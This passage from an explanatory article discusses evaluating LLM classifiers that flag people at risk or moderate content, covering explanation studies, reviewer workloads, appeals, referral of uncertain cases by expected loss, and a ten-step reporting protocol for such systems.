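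Training explanations on people's decisions may work better. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge whether short posts were written by a person or by AI, using explanations that hinted at what to look for but gave no verdict. With hints from leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, people were right only 51.3% of the time.

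The team used 21,263 of these decisions to train a program that predicts how people respond to a hint, then trained a language model to write hints that should lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment with 693 people, accuracy was 63.7% with these hints, 51.0% with hints trained to suit an AI judge's preferences, and 55.1% with hints trained on simulated decisions. This is good evidence that how much a judge likes an explanation is a poor guide to how useful it is.

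The experiment had no group without hints, so it does not show how much even the best hints helped. When a language model took the volunteers' place, it was right 76.4% of the time, more often than people with the best hints. A service that needs only correct labels might therefore do better to use the model.

### Reviewers, danger and appeals

If nobody reviews the flags, as on a platform that suspends accounts automatically, Model A is better on both measures. It misses 20 cases, compared with 30 for Model B, and raises 490 false flags, compared with 686. B's reasons might still help an auditor find faults, but they would not change what happens when someone is flagged.

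Sensitivity also matters more when people are in immediate danger. If a crisis service responds to flags automatically, for example by showing a helpline number, A reaches 180 people at risk and B reaches 170 before any review. If people have to wait for a reviewer, the length of the queue matters. Staff who check 50 flags an hour would need about 13 hours for A's flags and 17 for B's. They would have to read B's about 28% faster to finish in the same time. Short reasons might make that possible, or help staff decide whom to contact first.

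A right of appeal makes reasons more valuable. Suppose appeals overturn 20% of wrongful flags when people receive a bare flag and 50% when they receive reasons. A's 245 wrongful flags would fall to 196. Even with misleading reasons, B's 412 would fall to 206, almost as low as A's total. But reasons help only if they give people something they can dispute, and a successful appeal may come too late for someone the police have already visited. Appeals also don't help people at risk whom the model never flagged.

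### Referring uncertain cases to a person

So far the model has labelled everyone and staff have reviewed only the people it flagged. A system can also act on the clear cases and refer the uncertain ones to staff, including some it would not have flagged.

Suppose that a case has probability p of being a true one. Leaving it unflagged has an expected harm of m × p, and flagging it automatically has an expected harm of 1 − p. If reviewers make a mistake in a share ε of cases, referring it costs

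r + ε × (m × p + 1 − p)

With m = 20, r = 0.2 and ε = 10%, referral is the best choice when p is between about 2% and 24%. Below that range, a review adds more expected loss than it prevents, and above it, an automatic flag has a lower expected loss than a review. The upper limit is low because a missed case counts for much more than a wrongful flag. If an automatic flag could lead to a police visit, a wrongful one would be far more harmful and the range would be much wider.

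This calculation needs probabilities that people can trust. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so a model that reasons first might refer few of its mistakes for review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised their confidence without making it more accurate, so the researchers left that step out.

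Researchers trained a small statistical model to predict whether an LLM's label was right, using the LLM's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had answered that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not clearly cover the case. These two answers are a very brief form of explanation. A platform can send cases with the first answer to a senior reviewer and use those with the second to improve its rules. For GPT-4o mini, the whole system made 148 referrals on about 900 test items, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence measure.

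Bachar and colleagues also report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but this overstates the saving because their formula subtracts the cost of the errors that reviewers catch from a total that already excludes them. Under their assumptions, 148 reviews would cost about $80, while trusting every label would cost $127. The saving is therefore at most $47, and less once the remaining errors are included.

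Referring uncertain items to people helps more when a model is less confident in its wrong answers. In Hu's tests, referring the half of the items that Gemma-2-9B was least confident about cut its error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the rest was still 24.7%.

When staff can't review every doubtful case, checking the riskiest ones first is not always the best use of their time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, simulated a review of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone led to about 43 corrections. Ranking them by risk, severity and how easily a reviewer could correct them led to about 102, although both rankings picked out almost the same number of wrong answers.

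The second ranking also left more severe errors unchecked, because those were harder to correct. A crisis service that copied it might spend its time on easy cases while the most serious ones waited. The study used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, so the number of corrections partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about which errors people can fix. The study does suggest that short reasons could show staff which cases they could settle quickly by checking one fact.

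### A reporting protocol

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, warn that a reliable classifier does not make the whole system around it safe. An evaluation should therefore cover the model, its reasons and the people who use them. Evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down what happens after a flag, who reads the output and what they can check it against. Set the minimum standards and a range of values for m and r at the same time, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit a favourite model.
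2. Report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the service will use, for each language and group it serves. Give the number of true cases, the margin of error and the source of the reference labels. Calculate the positive predictive value for the rate of true cases expected in real use.
3. Run the same cases several times, then again with reworded messages and instructions. Report agreement on true cases separately, because it limits how high sensitivity can be.
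4. Score the coherence, faithfulness and expert alignment of the reasons separately, and count how often they cite evidence that is not in the message. Test faithfulness by editing messages and running the model again.
5. Randomly assign reviewers to see bare labels, labels with the model's reasons, or labels with reasons taken from another case. The last group shows how much of any benefit comes from the mere presence of text. Report the share of false flags they clear, the share of true flags they dismiss and the time they take.
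6. Include enough false flags in that trial. If reviewers clear 75% of 100 false flags, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which almost reaches the 64% at which Models A and B tie. With 300 it is about 5 points, or more if only a few reviewers take part.
7. If the system refers uncertain cases, report how many it refers, how often reviewers get them right, and the errors among the cases it handles alone. Count missed cases and false flags separately.
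8. Give the final results per 10,000 people: missed cases, wrongful flags, reviews, waiting time and successful appeals.
9. State what would change the recommendation. For the invented example, with m = 20, this could read: "Choose B if its reviewers clear 75% of false flags and a review costs less than a third as much as a wrongful flag. Choose A if they clear less than 64%."
10. After launch, look for missed cases in a random sample of unflagged people and in outside records, such as complaints or hospital admissions. Repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or the threshold changes.
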